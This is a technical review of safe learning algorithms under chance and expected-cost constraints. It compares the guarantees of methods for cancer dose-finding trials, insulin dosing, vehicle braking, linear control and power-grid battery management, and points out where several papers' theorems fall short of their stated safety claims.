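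A healthy machine can run at full power in every round and earn 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. To be safe with a worn machine, the learner must keep the sum of all u² at or below 2. The most it can earn within this limit is √(2T), or about 45 with T = 1,000, by using u = √(2/T) in every round. It could earn more by finding out that the machine is healthy and then exceeding the limit. Saligrama calls the first command that takes the sum above 2 the commitment. If the machine is worn, this command breaks the safety limit before the learner sees the reading it produces.

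#### Evidence needed and evidence available

Saligrama measures the evidence before commitment by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the readings are if the machine is healthy than if it is worn. At T = 1,000, the learner may commit on a worn machine with probability at most one in a million. To keep commitment this rare on a worn machine but likely on a healthy one, the learner needs about log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats of evidence. In general, it needs about 2 log T.

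A command u provides u²/2 nats of evidence. Before commitment, the sum of u² is at most 2, so the learner can collect at most 1 nat. Using many small commands does not help, because wear and evidence both scale with u². Waiting does not help either, because over a million rounds the learner would need 27.6 nats and could collect only 1.

The theorem turns this shortage into a bound on regret. If G is the reward that only a committed learner can earn and I is the available evidence, then regret on a healthy machine is at least

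G(½e^(−I) − T⁻²) − 1/T

With G = 955 and I = 1, this is about 176 over 1,000 rounds. Regret grows in proportion to T because G does and I doesn't grow with T.

The formula simplifies the result, and the exact version raises the bound to about 864. Even that understates the learner's loss. With normal noise, one can calculate the best possible test directly, and it would justify commitment in only about 0.04% of runs with a healthy machine, so the learner loses almost the entire 955.

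#### How special the example is

Regret is linear only because the machine might not wear at all. If a healthy machine had θ = 0.25, even a policy that knew this could earn only about 89 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 45 for the cautious plan. The learner would still lose a fixed share of this difference, but the difference would grow only like √T, so the average loss per round would shrink to zero.

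The result also depends on the margin being fixed. At T = 1,000, a margin of about 28 would supply the 13.8 nats, and a margin that grows like √T eventually supplies far more than 2 log T. This is one reason the √T rates for knapsacks do not contradict Saligrama's result, and another is that a knapsack learner observes its costs.

A sensor that measures the remaining margin can remove the obstacle without a larger margin. Suppose it has the same noise, and the learner stops after using up to half of the worn machine's margin. The two kinds of machine then differ by 1 in every later reading, so each reading adds half a nat of evidence, and 28 readings are enough, with no further risk. A margin that recovers also helps. If it regains 0.1 per round, the evidence grows by 0.05 nats per round and reaches 13.8 after about 256 rounds.

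Another option is to relax the safety requirement. Saligrama points out that the theorem does not cover rules that limit only the total amount of violation, because such rules let the learner try risky actions a few times.

### When safe learning can continue

Saligrama also shows that the learner can approach the best safe policy if it has a safe experiment that it can repeat indefinitely, with the system returning to the same starting state each time. If every repetition adds at least a fixed amount of information, and the lost reward is at most proportional to the error in the estimated parameter, regret is of order √(T log T). The proof covers a single unknown parameter, where the designer knows whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate it.

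His example is a vehicle that repeatedly approaches a wall from a distance of 1 and earns its initial speed as reward. Its braking strength θ is between 0.5 and 1.5. Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2θ), so the highest safe speed is √(2θ). The learner starts at a speed of 1, which is safe even for the weakest brakes. The vehicle brakes fully every time to stay safe, and each stop also gives a noisy reading of θ. The learner bases its next speed on the lower end of a confidence interval for θ. If θ is 1, the speed gradually rises towards 1.41.

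The learner needs to use the lower end of the interval. If it used its best estimate of θ, it would go too fast in half of all approaches, because the estimate is too high half of the time. After ten approaches, the chance of at least one collision would be 82%. More data would make each overshoot smaller but no less likely. In this example the safety margin can shrink to zero, because only the readings are noisy. If the braking itself varied, a limit on the realized stopping distance would also need a permanent margin, as in HP-UCB.

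Per-round limits usually leave room for repeated experiments, since a safe dose for one patient uses up none of the next patient's allowance. In HP-UCB's model with normal noise and κ = 0.5, every treated patient, whatever the dose, provides 2 nats of evidence about whether the expected cost of a full dose is 0 or 1. Seven patients are therefore enough to provide the 13.8 nats that the hidden-wear learner can never collect. If the noise were constant, small doses would provide less evidence, but the total would still grow with every patient. If the drug causes lasting organ damage, repeated doses to one patient are more like the worn machine, because each dose uses up part of a margin that does not recover.

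## Clinical dosing

Early cancer trials usually record harm as a yes-or-no outcome, based on whether the patient has a dose-limiting toxicity (a side effect too severe for the dose to count as tolerable). The trial looks for the maximum tolerated dose, which designers define using a target toxicity probability. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) gives typical ranges of 0.2 to 0.35 for the target and 3 to 10 for the number of doses.

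For a single patient with a yes-or-no toxicity outcome, limiting expected cost to 0.3 is the same as imposing a chance constraint with δ = 0.3. The two constraints differ when the designer limits the number of toxicities in a whole trial or measures harm on a graded scale.

Some definitions of the tolerated dose are not safety limits, because they allow a toxicity probability above the target. Aziz and colleagues define it as the dose whose toxicity probability is closest to the target. If the target is 0.30 and two neighbouring doses have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.38, the tolerated dose is the one at 0.38. Other designs use the highest dose whose probability is at or below the target, which would be the one at 0.20.

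A tolerance of 30% is also far larger than the 1% in the running example. With δ = 0.3 and normal noise, the exact dose limit in that example is 0.396, but HP-UCB's tail bound limits the dose to 0.282. At 0.282, about 6% of costs exceed the threshold, so a designer willing to accept 30% would give up more than a quarter of the allowable dose for more protection than they required.

### Escalation with overdose control

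In the continual reassessment method, a common trial design, each patient receives the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. If the estimate is too low, the patient can receive too high a dose. According to *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks developed escalation with overdose control to reduce the number of patients exposed to toxic doses.

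Escalation with overdose control keeps a probability distribution over the unknown tolerated dose and updates it as results come in. The next patient receives the dose that has a fixed probability α of exceeding the tolerated dose. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, call α the feasibility bound and note that trials have used the method.

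Suppose that, given the current data, the tolerated dose is normally distributed with a mean of 100 mg and a standard deviation of 20 mg. With α = 0.25, the next patient receives 86.5 mg. Once more data have reduced the standard deviation to 5 mg, with the mean unchanged, the dose rises to 96.6 mg.

To convert these doses into risks for a patient, the original method uses a logistic dose-toxicity curve. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* describes this curve, in which the log-odds of toxicity rise linearly with the dose. If the risk is 5% at 20 mg and 30% at a true tolerated dose of 100 mg, it is 23% at 86.5 mg and 28% at 96.6 mg. With more data, the caution that α provides shrinks and the patient's risk rises towards 30%. The bound α therefore plays a role like that of δ′ in HP-UCB, since it deals with uncertainty about a parameter.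 The target toxicity probability is the counterpart of δ.

*GUIP1*, an article on software for these designs, describes the guarantee as a limit on the expected proportion of patients who receive more than the tolerated dose. The expected proportion is an average over everything the designer considers possible before the trial. All patients in a trial share one tolerated dose, so their overdoses tend to occur together. An expected proportion of 25% could mean that a quarter of patients are overdosed in every trial, or that every patient is overdosed in one trial out of four.

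Some designers raise α during a trial because they want to be most careful at the start. Wheeler and colleagues warn that this can produce incoherent escalation, where the dose goes up just after a patient has a severe toxicity. In the example above, suppose the patient on 86.5 mg has a toxicity, which lowers the estimate from 100 to 98 mg without changing the standard deviation. If the schedule raises α to 0.30 at the same time, the next patient receives 87.5 mg.

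### Limiting the observed toxicity rate

Some bandit designs state their safety limit in terms of the toxicities that actually occur. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, propose an algorithm called Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation (SEEDA). It tries to treat patients as effectively as possible while satisfying

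P((Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/n ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where Yₜ is 1 if patient t has a toxicity and 0 otherwise, and θ is the highest acceptable rate. This is a chance constraint on a realized total. The theorem that is supposed to establish it, however, replaces each outcome Yₜ with the toxicity probability of the dose that patient t received, and adds some slack to θ. It therefore bounds the average risk and leaves out the luck of the individual patients.

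That luck has a large effect in a trial of realistic size. Suppose 30 patients all receive a dose with a toxicity probability of exactly 0.3. The average toxicity probability meets a limit of 0.3, but more than nine patients have a toxicity in 41% of such trials. Keeping this chance below 5% would require a dose with a toxicity probability of about 0.193. The table repeats the calculation for larger trials, assuming patients' outcomes are independent.

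| Patients | Toxicities allowed at a limit of 30% | Chance of exceeding this at a true rate of 0.3 | True rate that keeps the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 41% | 0.193 |
| 60 | 18 | 44% | 0.218 |
| 900 | 270 | 48% | 0.276 |

Shen and colleagues simulated trials with 300 groups of three patients, a size at which the gap between the two limits is small. Real phase I cancer trials generally enrol 30 to 50 patients, according to *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*. With that few patients, the gap is about a third of the permitted rate.

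#### Which doses SEEDA tries

SEEDA is less cautious than its description suggests. It models the toxicity probability of a dose as bᵃ, where b lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the dose, and it estimates the exponent a. A larger exponent means a less toxic drug. When SEEDA checks a dose against the toxicity limit, it first adds a margin to its estimate of a, which gives an optimistic toxicity value. For example, if b is 0.5, the estimate of a is 1.2 and the margin is 0.5, the toxicity value is 0.31 and the dose passes a limit of 0.35. The dose would fail with no margin, which gives 0.44, or with the margin subtracted, which gives 0.62.

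Shen and colleagues prove that safe doses are likely to pass and that unsafe doses are likely to fail once enough patients have been treated. These results do not establish their claim that the doses that pass are safe with high confidence. SEEDA is thus optimistic about harm, like RC-LCB. Shen and colleagues also prove that the expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a constant, however long the trial runs.

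The algorithm also begins by giving every dose once, including the most toxic. In one of the paper's test cases, the five doses have toxicity probabilities of 0.01, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. The average toxicity probability over the first five patients is therefore 0.41, which exceeds a limit of 0.35. The safety theorem can't be right as printed, because the paper states it for any number of patients and arbitrarily small slack.

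In the main simulation, the toxicity limit was 0.35 and two of the six doses were unsafe, with toxicity probabilities of 0.45 and 0.60. SEEDA gave these two doses to 17% of patients, or about 155 of 900, while the continual reassessment method gave them to 63%. SEEDA still met its limit comfortably, with an average toxicity probability of about 0.20, because many other patients received doses well below the limit.

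#### SDF-Bayes and C3T-Budget

In *SDF-Bayes*, Lee, Shen and colleagues (2021) look for the tolerated combination of two drugs. Their constraint is also on the observed toxicity rate, which may exceed the target by up to 0.05, but their proposition again covers only the average toxicity probability. The probability in the proposition is calculated from the designer's prior and model, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

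SDF-Bayes keeps a running toxicity allowance. Each patient adds 0.35 to it, and each combination already given subtracts a cautious estimate of its toxicity probability. The algorithm picks the combination most likely to be the tolerated one and gives it if its cautious estimate fits within the remaining allowance. Suppose ten patients have received combinations with a cautious estimate of 0.25 each. The allowance for the eleventh patient is then 3.85 − 2.5 = 1.35. No toxicity probability exceeds 1, so the safety rule would allow any combination. The only remaining protection is that the algorithm is unlikely to rank a very toxic combination first.

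Lee and colleagues counted actual toxicities in their simulations, with 60 patients per trial and a target of 0.30. If every patient had a toxicity probability of exactly 0.30, the observed rate would exceed 0.35 in 16% of trials. SDF-Bayes kept the share of trials above 0.35 within the permitted 5% on all five test cases. Without its safety rule, the same algorithm exceeded 0.35 in 41% of trials on one of them. This is decent evidence that the method can control the realized rate, but it comes from the simulations, not the proposition.

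Another of their simulations shows that an acceptable overall toxicity rate can hide an excessive rate in one group of patients. SDF-Bayes was run as if all 80 patients were alike, although group A tolerated the drugs less well than group B. The overall toxicity rate exceeded its limit in 0.4% of trials, but the rate in group A exceeded its limit in 73%. With a separate model and limit for each group and equal recruitment, the figure for group A fell to about 3%.

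The separate limits still get harder to meet as groups get smaller. When the algorithm already had data on group B from an earlier trial, it recruited fewer patients from it. As the group's share of recruits fell from 48% to 28%, its observed rate went from breaking the limit in 5% of trials to breaking it in 21%. Lee and colleagues explain that a small group offers fewer chances to balance out the risk.

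An earlier design, C3T-Budget, also has a separate toxicity limit for each subgroup. Lee, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, require each subgroup's average toxicity to stay within its limit with high probability. But they define this average as an expected value, which is a fixed number, so the probability that it stays within the limit can only be 0 or 1. Their guarantee is again a bound on the average toxicity probability, with slack.

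C3T-Budget uses the same optimistic test as SEEDA and gives every dose once in each subgroup. The paper's simulation has three subgroups and six doses, so 18 patients receive these first doses, and five of the 18 doses are unsafe. On average they cause 2.55 toxicities. This has little effect on the overall toxicity rate in a trial of 400 patients, which was 19%, compared with 32% for a standard contextual bandit without a safety rule. In a trial of 30 patients, more than half would receive these first doses.

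### Graded harm

*Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose* applies a chance constraint to graded harm. It models a patient's toxicity score as a dose-dependent mean plus normally distributed noise, and counts a score at or above a set threshold as a dose-limiting toxicity. The constraint limits the probability of such a toxicity, so noisier scores lower the tolerated dose.

The trial design combines this constraint with overdose control and a direct limit on realized harm. Enrolment stops once a group of three patients brings the total to five or more toxicities, so a trial of up to 45 patients can have at most seven. At a toxicity rate of 30%, the fifth toxicity would occur after about 17 patients on average.

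The version tested is less cautious in one respect, because it never lowers the dose. Even if new data suggest that the current dose is too high, the next patients still receive it until the stopping rule ends the trial. In simulations with seven dose-toxicity curves, the paper's two tree-based models caused the fewest toxicities and the fewest overdoses on four curves.

HP-UCB would be hard to use in a typical phase I trial. In the running example, its dose limit drops after the first patient and takes 34 informative rounds to recover, which is most of such a trial. Overdose control avoids this drop by starting from a prior distribution, but it depends on that prior.

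#### Does the spread grow with the dose?

Dragazis and Pacchiano assume that noise scales with dose. For drugs, they support this by citing earlier work and do not measure the noise themselves. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose* instead assumes that the noise has the same spread at every dose.

HP-UCB's model requires the standard deviation of harm to be proportional to its mean, which is not the case for yes-or-no harm. If the probability of toxicity is p, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). As p rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.46, but falls from 4.4 to 1.5 times the mean.

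For graded harm, whether the spread of toxicity scores changes with dose can depend on the scale. If the spread is the same at every dose on a log scale, it grows in proportion to the typical score on the original scale. The assumptions of constant spread and growing spread could therefore both be right for the same drug.

A wrong assumption about how noise varies with dose can lead the designer to choose too high a dose. Suppose the running example describes the true harm, with noise proportional to the dose, and the designer tolerates a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold. The correct dose is 0.396. A designer who measures the noise at a dose of 0.15 and assumes it stays the same at other doses would choose 0.461, at which 43% of patients exceed the threshold. Results at higher doses would eventually reveal the mistake, but only after some patients had received those doses.

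### Insulin

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin at meals, in doses they can vary almost continuously. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose above 180 mg/dl, which causes damage over the years. Too much can push it below 70 mg/dl, and a severe low can be fatal within hours, so the realized level after each dose matters more than the average.

#### Safe Bayesian optimization

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022) tested a dosing algorithm on ten virtual adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for pre-clinical trials. Each virtual patient ate the same meal, with 80 g of carbohydrate, up to 15 times. The first dose was 0.5 units of insulin, and the algorithm could give up to 20 units.

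After each meal, the algorithm updates its prediction of the lowest glucose reading for every possible dose, along with a margin of uncertainty. It then adds a penalty based on the logarithm of the distance between the lower end of that margin and 70 mg/dl. The penalty grows without limit as this distance approaches zero, so the algorithm always chooses a dose that appears safe.

The algorithm found the best dose within five meals for all ten patients. Sensor noise pushed some glucose readings below 70 mg/dl, but the true glucose level, which the simulator also records, stayed above 70 after every meal. A competing method, which only weighs each dose by its estimated probability of being safe, tried doses that would have been fatal in a real patient.

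As usual in safe Bayesian optimization, the safety theorem covers only the underlying relation between dose and lowest glucose, which is the right target when the only noise is sensor noise. If anything, sensor noise makes this algorithm more conservative, because the lowest of many noisy readings tends to be lower than the lowest true level. But real patients also respond differently to the same dose from day to day, and Krishnamoorthy and Doyle left variation in insulin sensitivity to later work. The experiment therefore didn't test the kind of noise that would require a realized-cost limit.

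*Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022), a more realistic follow-up, simulated three meals a day of random size for three weeks, again with ten virtual adults. The algorithm is contextual because it took into account the size of each meal and the glucose level beforehand. Glucose fell just below 70 mg/dl five times in about 630 meals, and never below 54, the level that marks a severe low. Three of the five lows occurred in one patient and two in another, so an average over all ten understates the risk for those two.

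#### Aiming for the middle of a range

In *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits*, Demirel, Ozdemir and Tekin (2021) present SALE-LTS, an algorithm that chooses insulin doses to bring glucose after a meal as close as possible to 112.5 mg/dl, under the constraint that the expected level stays between 70 and 180 mg/dl. They simulated 30 virtual patients, including children and adolescents, with 30 different meals per patient and 15 doses per meal, or 13,500 doses in all. The table gives the share of doses after which glucose was below 70 mg/dl.

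| Method | First dose for each meal | All doses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose calculator, tuned to each patient | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| SALE-LTS without its safety rule | 19.0% | 2.26% |
| SALE-LTS | 0.1% | 0.06% |

The safety rule prevented nearly all of the early lows, but much of this success was due to the calculator, whose recommendations served as the known safe doses. Demirel and colleagues had tuned the calculator until more than 99% of its doses were safe, and they acknowledge that such tuning is difficult for real patients.

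In a smaller comparison, SALE-LTS and a group of clinicians each saw 20 past meals for five virtual patients and then chose doses for 20 new ones. None of the doses caused low glucose. Glucose was too high after 41% of the clinicians' doses, 15% of those from an untuned calculator and 8% of those from SALE-LTS.

The limit on expected glucose would allow an average of exactly 70 mg/dl, at which glucose would fall below 70 after about half of all meals. Such lows were rare because the algorithm's target is 112.5 mg/dl, far from either limit. Glucose after SALE-LTS doses had a standard deviation of 9.9 mg/dl across all patients and meals. If we take this as the noise scale and use the sub-Gaussian tail bound, a limit on realized glucose with a 1% tolerance would require an average of at least 100 mg/dl. The target already meets this requirement, so the stricter limit would have changed little.

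The lower limit matters more when patients' responses vary more. Above a noise scale of 14 mg/dl, it rules out the target of 112.5, so the algorithm has to aim higher. Above about 18 mg/dl, no average glucose level satisfies both limits with a 1% violation probability for each, because the margins needed above 70 and below 180 overlap. If the noise is normal and the designer knows its spread, this threshold rises to about 24 mg/dl. HP-UCB can always choose a smaller dose, but a diabetic patient who skips insulin after a meal is likely to end up above 180. When both limits cannot be met, the designer has to accept a higher violation probability or find a way to make the response more predictable.

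## Vehicles, robots and power systems

A limit on average cost lets safe rounds offset unsafe ones, which makes little sense when an unsafe round means a collision or an overloaded power line. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study such a limit for systems that run indefinitely without a reset. They sum signed violations, so one step that misses its requirement by 1 and ten steps that each beat it by 0.1 add up to zero. This suits one of their examples, a wireless transmitter with a limit on average delay, because short delays can make up for long ones.

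Averaging over the noise is just as unsuitable. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, simulated emergency stops from about 30 m/s (67 mph), with random variation in speed, grip, slope, mass and air drag. The mean stopping distance was 79.2 m. If a car starts braking 79.2 m from an obstacle, its expected stopping distance is within the limit, but it hits the obstacle about 47% of the time. The figure is below 50% because a few very long stops pull the mean above the median. Reducing the risk to 1% requires 111.1 m, which is 40% more.

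### Is faster motion less predictable?

Dragazis and Pacchiano give no measurements for their claim that fast robots and cars can be harder to predict.

The physics of braking supports their noise model. A car's stopping distance is v²/(2a), for speed v and deceleration a. If differences in brakes and road surface change 1/a by 10% from one stop to the next, the stopping distance at a given speed also changes by 10%, so its mean and spread both grow with the square of the speed. This matches their model exactly when α is the speed as a fraction of top speed and g(α) = α².

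Uncertainty about the initial speed widens the spread of stopping distances in proportion to speed, not to its square. Karjol and Alawneh's simulation gives the initial speed a standard deviation of 2 m/s. By the formula above, this alone gives the stopping distance a standard deviation of about 10 m at 30 m/s, and would give 5 m at 15 m/s. Random slopes alone give about 6 m and 1.5 m respectively. Together, the two sources give 11.7 m at 30 m/s and 5.2 m at 15 m/s. A designer who measured 11.7 m at the higher speed and scaled it by the square of the speed would expect only 2.9 m at the lower speed, and would leave too small a margin there.

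Track test results are less clear-cut. *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), a report by the American Automobile Association (AAA), lists individual runs in which cars had to brake automatically for a stationary dummy car. The table shows the results for a 2024 Subaru Outback, with five runs at each speed.

| Speed | Distance at which braking began | Gap left after stopping |
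|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 14–15 ft | 3.6–4.5 ft |
| 25 mph | 45–49 ft | 6.0–7.1 ft |
| 35 mph | 95–99 ft | 6.3–8.0 ft |
| 45 mph | 146–155 ft | 5.3–6.0 ft |
| 55 mph | 93–209 ft | None; hit the dummy at 8–29 mph |

Up to 45 mph, the gap varied by less than two feet at each speed, and it varied least at 45 mph. At 55 mph, the braking point varied by 116 feet and the car hit the dummy every time. A 2024 Nissan Rogue also stopped in time in all five runs at 45 mph. In both of its runs at 55 mph, it neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver had to swerve. Five runs per speed are too few to estimate a noise scale, but a smooth curve g fitted to the results up to 45 mph would not have predicted the failures at 55 mph.

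The evidence on robots is mixed too. *Close-range Human Following Control on a Cane-type Robot with Multi-camera Fusion* (2023) reports larger average tracking errors at higher speeds, although not in every direction. A larger average error does not necessarily mean a wider spread. *Feature Tracks are not Zero-Mean Gaussian* (2023) compares programs that follow points through a series of camera images. On simulated data, errors spread out as speed increased for one program but not for another.

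Noise can be greatest when a machine is hardly moving. In *Environmentally Adaptive Control Including Variance Minimization Using Stochastic Predictive Network*, Kawaharazuka, Shinjo and colleagues (2024) simulated a simple mobile robot whose noise they set about 30 times higher at a standstill than at 3 m/s. They also used a real robot, Fetch, which has four passive casters. They expect its variance to rise with speed, but its behaviour also depends on the floor and on the direction of the casters, which its previous movement determines. After turning on the spot, Fetch often gets stuck when it tries to reverse. A controller that penalized predicted variance rolled the robot forward first to realign the casters. A fixed curve g(α) cannot describe this noise, because the noise depends on what the robot did before.

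### What a bandit leaves out

A contextual bandit treats each round separately, but a vehicle's speed now determines what it can do a second later. Suppose a car is 60 m from an obstacle, sets its speed once per second, and can brake at no more than 6 m/s². At 25 m/s, it travels 25 m in the next second without a collision, so it is certain to satisfy a per-round limit on collisions. But it is then 35 m from the obstacle and needs 25²/12 ≈ 52 m to stop, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

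To keep a safe option open, the car has to satisfy

v + v²/12 ≤ 60

which limits its speed to 21.5 m/s. If the deceleration is normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², keeping the risk of a collision at 1% lowers the limit to 19.7 m/s.

Dragazis and Pacchiano's model rules out this trap by assuming that zero is a safe action in every round. Under that assumption, HP-UCB's safety guarantee would still hold if earlier actions influenced later contexts, but a car travelling at 25 m/s cannot choose a speed of zero for the next second. Regret does not capture this problem either, because it compares each action with the best one in the context that came up and so leaves out the reward the learner lost by getting into a bad situation.

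Reinforcement learning models these effects, but Wachi and colleagues point out that conventional algorithms assume the learner can eventually reach any state from any other. This is false if the learner cannot recover from a catastrophic action. They cite a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel that drops the assumption and requires the learner to be able to return to its safe starting state.

A designer who knows the dynamics can sometimes include an action's future effects in the cost, as the formula above does by limiting stopping distance instead of collisions. If the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to estimate them while staying safe.

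### Keeping a linear system within its limits

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, solve this problem for linear systems. The state x, such as a robot's position and velocity, follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where u is the control input and w is normal noise. The learner observes the state but does not know the matrices A and B. It tries to minimize a quadratic penalty on x and u, subject to

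P(aᵀzₜ ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ in every step t

Here z combines x and u, and the vector a selects the quantity that must stay below b. There can be several such limits.

For example, suppose we measure a robot's distance to the left of its lane's centre line, counting distances to the right as negative. At each step, the controller reduces this distance to a fraction f of its value, and new noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m is added. The long-run mean distance is zero for any f between 0 and 1, so a limit of 1 m on the expected distance rules out none of these controllers, however widely the robot swings. The long-run standard deviation of the distance is 0.3/√(1 − f²) m. With f = 0.9, it is 0.69 m, and the robot is more than 1 m to the left of the line about 7% of the time.

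Because the long-run distance is normal with mean zero, the chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on variance:

Var(aᵀz) ≤ (b/Φ⁻¹(1 − δ))²

The normal quantile Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is 2.33 for δ = 0.01, so the standard deviation can be at most 0.43 m, and f at most about 0.72. The noise has the same scale at every step, but the controller determines how much of it builds up, so the spread of the outcome depends on the learner's actions.

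The algorithm first applies random inputs for on the order of √T steps, then works in phases. At the start of each phase, it estimates A and B and finds the covariance of x and u that would give the lowest penalty under favourable values of both matrices. It mixes this target with the covariance under a known safe controller until the result passes a pessimistic test, a technique from safe linear bandits. It moves to the new target gradually because, after an abrupt change, the actual variance could differ from the target for some time.

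The guarantee requires a known controller that keeps the system stable and meets every limit with a margin. This controller replaces the zero dose, but the designer has to find it. The noise must be normally distributed and affect every part of the state. The algorithm also needs the noise covariance as an input, and the designer must know an upper bound on the size of A and B.

Under these assumptions, regret is of order √T with high probability, which is the best possible rate even without constraints. Earlier methods for systems with more than one dimension had regret of order T^(2/3), but they kept the state within its limits for every possible sequence of bounded disturbances. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the weaker safety requirement.

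The violation probability is also an average over the states the system might be in. With f = 0.7, the robot exceeds its limit in 0.9% of steps overall, but if it is already 0.95 m to the left, its chance of exceeding the limit in the next step is 13%. HP-UCB's guarantee is stricter in this respect because it is conditional on the current context.

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest using Cantelli's inequality to cover noise that is not normally distributed. In the robot example, this would replace 2.33 with 9.95 and reduce the permitted standard deviation to 0.10 m. No controller could achieve that, because the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of 0.3 m.

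### Limiting the chance of a costly trajectory

For harm that accumulates over many steps, Lu and Yi limit the probability that the total cost of a trajectory exceeds a budget d:

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

The discount factor γ is below 1, so later costs count for less. The cost of each step is a known function of the state and the action, but the learner does not know how likely each next state is.

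As in Sauté RL, the learner keeps track of the remaining budget. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability of eventually exceeding the budget from state s at step h, with b of the budget left. If the policy chooses action a, then

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − γʰc(s, a), h + 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of q is 1 once the budget is negative, and 0 if the last step ends without overspending. (Lu and Yi cut off the infinite sum at a distant step and reserve a little of the budget for the rest.)

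Suppose a power line has a 20% chance of an overload in each of three hours. Each overload costs 1, the budget is 1, and there is no discounting. The calculation runs backwards:

| Hours left | Risk if the budget is used up | Risk if a budget of 1 remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| 3 | – | 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 4% = 10.4% |

When the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, it uses the least favourable values in a confidence set. If the data cannot rule out a 25% chance of overload per hour, the result is 15.6%, so the policy fails a 15% tolerance until more data arrive. The learner builds one confidence set for each state and action and uses these sets to check every policy, so it does not need new samples for each of the exponentially many policies.

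#### How much data it takes

With |S| states and |A| actions, the required number of samples is of order

|S||A| · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

ignoring logarithms. Here ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is again the safety gap. The term with ε depends on γ and ε in the same way as in problems without a constraint, and in problems with an expected-cost limit that the learner may exceed slightly. Like the safety term with ρ, it is unavoidable in the worst case. Expected-cost limits that allow no excess also have a safety term, but it uses a different kind of gap, so the two are not directly comparable.

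The safety term in the bracket can easily dominate the reward term. With γ = 0.85, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0035, the safety term is about 544,000 and the reward term is about 30,000.

The theory assumes a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action on request, so its guarantees do not cover a system that learns in operation. It also assumes that each action has only a few possible next states, and that a solver can find a nearly optimal policy among the policies that pass the test, however long the search takes.

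#### The battery on a 14-bus grid

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulation of the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 connection points. The learner controls a 48 MWh battery, which it can charge or discharge at 6 or 12 MW or leave idle. The state consists of the battery's charge, the time of day and demand, which gives 176 states and 880 state-action pairs. The cost of a step is twice the fraction by which the most heavily loaded line exceeds its capacity, capped at 1. The probability that the discounted total cost exceeds 0.30 must be at most 15%. A 15% overload in the first step is enough to reach the 0.30 limit.

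The comparison method limits expected total cost to 0.045. This guarantees the same chance constraint because, by Markov's inequality, the probability that total cost reaches 0.30 is then at most 0.045/0.30, or 15%. With 1,000 samples per pair, neither method could certify any policy. The chance-constrained method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples per pair. With 5,000, it returned the best of its 145 candidate policies in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method returned no policy with 10,000 samples per pair but succeeded in every trial with 20,000.

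With perfect knowledge of the system, the best rewards on the grid would be 4.464 under the chance constraint and 4.455 under the expected-cost limit, a difference of 0.2%. The chance-constrained method's main benefit there was therefore that it needed less data. In a smaller synthetic problem with 8 million samples per pair, the difference in reward was 11%. Lu and Yi did not test an ordinary limit of 0.30 on expected cost, so the experiment does not show how often costs would exceed 0.30 under such a limit.

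Discounting also suits a power grid poorly. By the ninth step, a cost's weight has fallen to 0.27, so if no line has been overloaded before then, even an overload of 50% or more stays within the budget. That overload could do as much damage as one in the first step.

### Tasks with a reset

A bandit model is adequate when each round is a complete task and the system returns to the same condition before the next one. AAA's track tests are close to this. The drivers had at least 2,000 feet to reach a steady speed before each run, and they switched the car off and on again afterwards. The approach speed is the action, and the outcome of the whole run determines the cost. The simulated Franka arm is similar, because each trial tested one choice of controller settings.

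Suppose a delivery vehicle must be able to stop within 60 m on each trip. From its top speed of 30 m/s, it needs 75 m on average, with a noise scale of 7.5 m. If stopping distance scales with g(α) = α², an expected-cost limit allows 26.8 m/s. A realized-cost limit with δ = 0.01, calculated from the tail bound, allows 23.5 m/s. The realized-cost limit on g(α) is 23% lower than the expected-cost limit, but the allowed speed is only 12% lower because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

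However, the reset between trips has to be complete. Repeated hard braking heats the brakes and lengthens later stops, which Karjol and Alawneh do not model. If the brakes do not have time to cool between trips, the designer can add their temperature to the context so that HP-UCB lowers the speed when the brakes are hot. But HP-UCB would still choose the highest speed that is safe for the current trip, without accounting for how much that heats the brakes for the next one.
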